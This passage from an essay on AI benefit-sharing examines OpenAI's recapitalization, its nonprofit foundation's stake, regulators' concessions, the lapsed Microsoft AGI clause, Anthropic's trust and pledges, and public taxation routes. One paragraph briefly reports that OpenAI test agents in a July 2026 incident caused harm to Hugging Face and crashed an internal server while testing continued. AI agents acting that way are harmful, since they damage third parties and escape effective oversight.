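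In a letter to employees, published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman gave two main reasons for dropping the capped structure. The first was that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to supply its services to everyone who wanted them, and might eventually need trillions. The second was that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

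The second reason closely resembles the change in thinking at Oxford, from a single winner to many actors. But Altman thought that a world of many developers needed fewer special rules for OpenAI, whereas the Oxford researchers thought it needed more agreements about sharing.

This isn't a very convincing argument about fairness. If competition keeps any one company from earning an enormous profit, investors will never reach their caps, so the caps cost them money only if OpenAI becomes as dominant as people once feared.

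The argument that a cap on investors' returns puts a company at a disadvantage is stronger when it concerns raising money, because investors can choose similar companies without a cap. OpenAI had already argued in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it needed to offer conventional terms, as others in its field did. Critics of the Windfall Clause had predicted this problem for any firm that promised to share its profits before its rivals did.

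The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and made the business a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. At that point, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own the same kind of ordinary shares, with no limit on returns.

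Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the capped investors and employees could have received C in total, the nonprofit would have got everything after that, and the company eventually pays out V. Under the old structure the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the new one it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V

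which gives V ≈ 1.35C. OpenAI hasn't published the total of its caps, so take C to be $1 trillion for illustration. If the company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit now gets $260 billion instead of nothing. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on the profits from an extreme success in return for getting more money, and getting it sooner, if OpenAI is only moderately successful. It kept a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the nonprofit gets what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity". This restores a little of the old design, but OpenAI hasn't specified how much equity the nonprofit would receive.

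In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the value taken from the nonprofit in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He counts the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps as property it already had. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. The dispute is hard to settle because the old claim was worth a great deal only if OpenAI had a real chance of enormous profits, and nobody knows how large that chance was. Whatever the claim was worth, the cap covered exactly the case the Windfall Clause is for, and it lasted six and a half years without any payment coming due under it.

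### Twenty concessions

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That includes the girl in Azerbaijan from the policy desiderata paper, so the attorney general represented her in the negotiations, though only voters in Delaware, a small American state, elect the attorney general.

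Jennings and Bonta agreed not to block OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. The Californian agreement, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is more binding than anything OpenAI had promised before. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Almost all the commitments are about control, safety and oversight. None limits what investors can earn or requires the company to give away any of its profits. The nonprofit can agree to a change of control of the company if it gives the attorney general 21 days' notice.

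Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions and assessed each of them in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, for which there was little public evidence. It found partial compliance on one and possible breaches of three, and couldn't yet judge the other three. These were its findings on some of the most important:

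| OpenAI's commitment | The critics' assessment |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model | Compliant |
| The company publishes the Charter | Compliant |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission | Possible breach, given the year's security incidents |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Possible breach, with no sign of any staff for oversight |
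| Most of the company's directors are independent | Possible breach, because many have business ties to OpenAI or its industry |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Too early to judge |
| The company reports publicly on its progress every year | Too early to judge |

The best evidence that the nonprofit has real power is testimony from the May 2026 trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted.

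The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence on the other side. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this at the time. Its members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit had no chief executive.

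Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays suggest that he overstated this. But people who run a company have difficulty overseeing it, and when the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

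On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the computer scientist who had argued against Bostrom's idea of a single winner in 2014. He became the second director to sit only on the foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, called this the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards.

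### A very rich foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of that value, though the comparison is a little unfair because it had held the shares for only two months. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By September its stake was worth nearly $200 billion, so $1 billion was about 0.5% of the stake. A private foundation in the United States has to spend 5% a year, which would be about $10 billion.

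In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI's foundation has since added work on jobs and supporting communities.

This is closer to the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched than to a universal payment. If the foundation divided its whole stake equally among the world's people, each would receive about $24. Spending it on medical research could easily benefit them more, but they have no vote on the decision.

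### What happened to the promises about AGI

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, contained another safeguard. Microsoft's commercial rights would cover only pre-AGI technology, so the most powerful systems would stay with an organisation the nonprofit controlled. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements.

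Its weakness was that somebody had to decide when OpenAI had built AGI. The Charter defines AGI by whether machines can outperform people, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would instead have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, the sum of about $100 billion mentioned above.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim to have built AGI. But Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032. The clause had therefore already lost most of its original purpose when, on 27 April 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the clause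 was dead. The new terms also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, which leaves OpenAI freer to work with other companies.

The day before, Altman (2026) had published five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*. They don't include the promise to stop competing with a safer project. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and other AGI efforts, to make sure they had solved serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

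That may be too strong, because the Charter, including the promise, is still on OpenAI's website, and the Californian agreement requires the company to publish it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still intends to keep the promise and to explain how. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and its closest rivals are not far behind. If any of those rivals counts as safety-conscious, it may already meet the Charter's two-year trigger.

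Altman's idea of sharing has also changed. In 2019 OpenAI planned to share the money through its nonprofit. The 2026 principles put more weight on giving everyone access to AI, and leave it to governments to consider "new economic models" for spreading prosperity. Cheap access to a powerful AI could be worth more to many people than a small cheque, and it reaches them without a distributor. But a company can raise its prices or withdraw the service. Access also does little for someone who has lost their job to the same system and has no other way to earn a living.

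### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic never had a profit cap. Its main safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, concerns who runs the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Those shares carry no right to profit, so the trust has no money to distribute.

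The filing also created a single new share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while it has enough employees' support.

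Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), compared this structure with Twitter's. Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned it down. But these directors decide under the law how much weight to give the public, and benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit.

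Anthropic's financial promises are separate from this structure. It has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. It also matches the shares employees pledge to donate, at up to three to one. Its founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which came to about $112 billion when Anthropic went public at $83 a share on 18 November 2026.

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least secure. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, quotes the filing's description of the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The amounts, timing and recipients are still undecided, and a founder could keep everything without breaking a contract. According to the US Treasury secretary, one founder was about to make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a government scheme of investment accounts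 for American children. It is unclear whether the gift will count towards the pledge.

The Public Benefit Fund is more solid, and it improves on the Windfall Clause in one respect. Within a week of the sale, at a share price of $87.64, the fund was worth about $74 billion and Anthropic's founders were worth roughly $140 billion. Yet Anthropic had reported a loss of about $80 billion, because its rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. A clause based on profit would therefore have collected nothing, while the gift of shares captured part of the company's rise in value.

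The fund would be less generous than the clause if profits became extremely large. It owns about 5% of Anthropic however large the company becomes, while the share a firm gives away under the clause would keep rising with its profit.

### Public and international routes

The companies initiated all these promises and chose the terms. A government could instead tax AI companies or take shares in them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares. The government could hold the shares in a public wealth fund, which invests on behalf of citizens and may pay them a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does.

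Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its first public sale, so 5% of it would be $75 billion. That is about $220 for each person in the United States, or about $9 for each person in the world.

Somebody also has to give up the shares. If OpenAI issued new ones, every owner's stake would shrink slightly, and a foundation stake of 26% would fall to 24.7%. If OpenAI took the whole 5% from the foundation, that stake would fall to 21%. Money meant for all of humanity would then go to one government, and OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing. OpenAI hasn't said which it intends.

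One advantage of a tax is that companies can't opt out. Like the Windfall Clause, a tax on profits would collect nothing from a developer that was losing money, but a tax on revenue would. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what companies earn each time someone uses their models. A company with $100 billion in such revenue and no profit would owe $3 billion, although it might pass some of that on to its customers.

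Neither a tax nor a public stake would normally help people in other countries. A leading country might still share benefits for the strategic reasons that GovAI's researchers discussed in their 2025 work on international benefit-sharing. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched another way to share internationally, the Windfall Trust. A nonprofit has since taken up the name and the general idea.

| Route | Who pays | Who receives | Is it binding? |
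|---|---|---|---|
| 5% public stake | Owners of the AI companies, perhaps including OpenAI's foundation | The US government | Not yet, since it is only a proposal |
| Tax on AI revenue | AI companies, and probably their customers | The government that levies it | Yes, if a legislature passes it |
| International benefit-sharing | Leading countries and their companies | Other countries, perhaps only those that accept safety standards | Only if governments write it into an agreement |
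| Windfall Trust | Firms that sign a Windfall Clause | Every person, or every adult, equally | Yes for firms that sign, but none appears to have done so |

The measures that can force a company to pay benefit people in only one country, so sharing the money worldwide depends on someone volunteering to do it. A government could close this gap by taxing its AI companies and sending part of the revenue abroad, but its voters would have to agree at a time when many of them might be losing their jobs.
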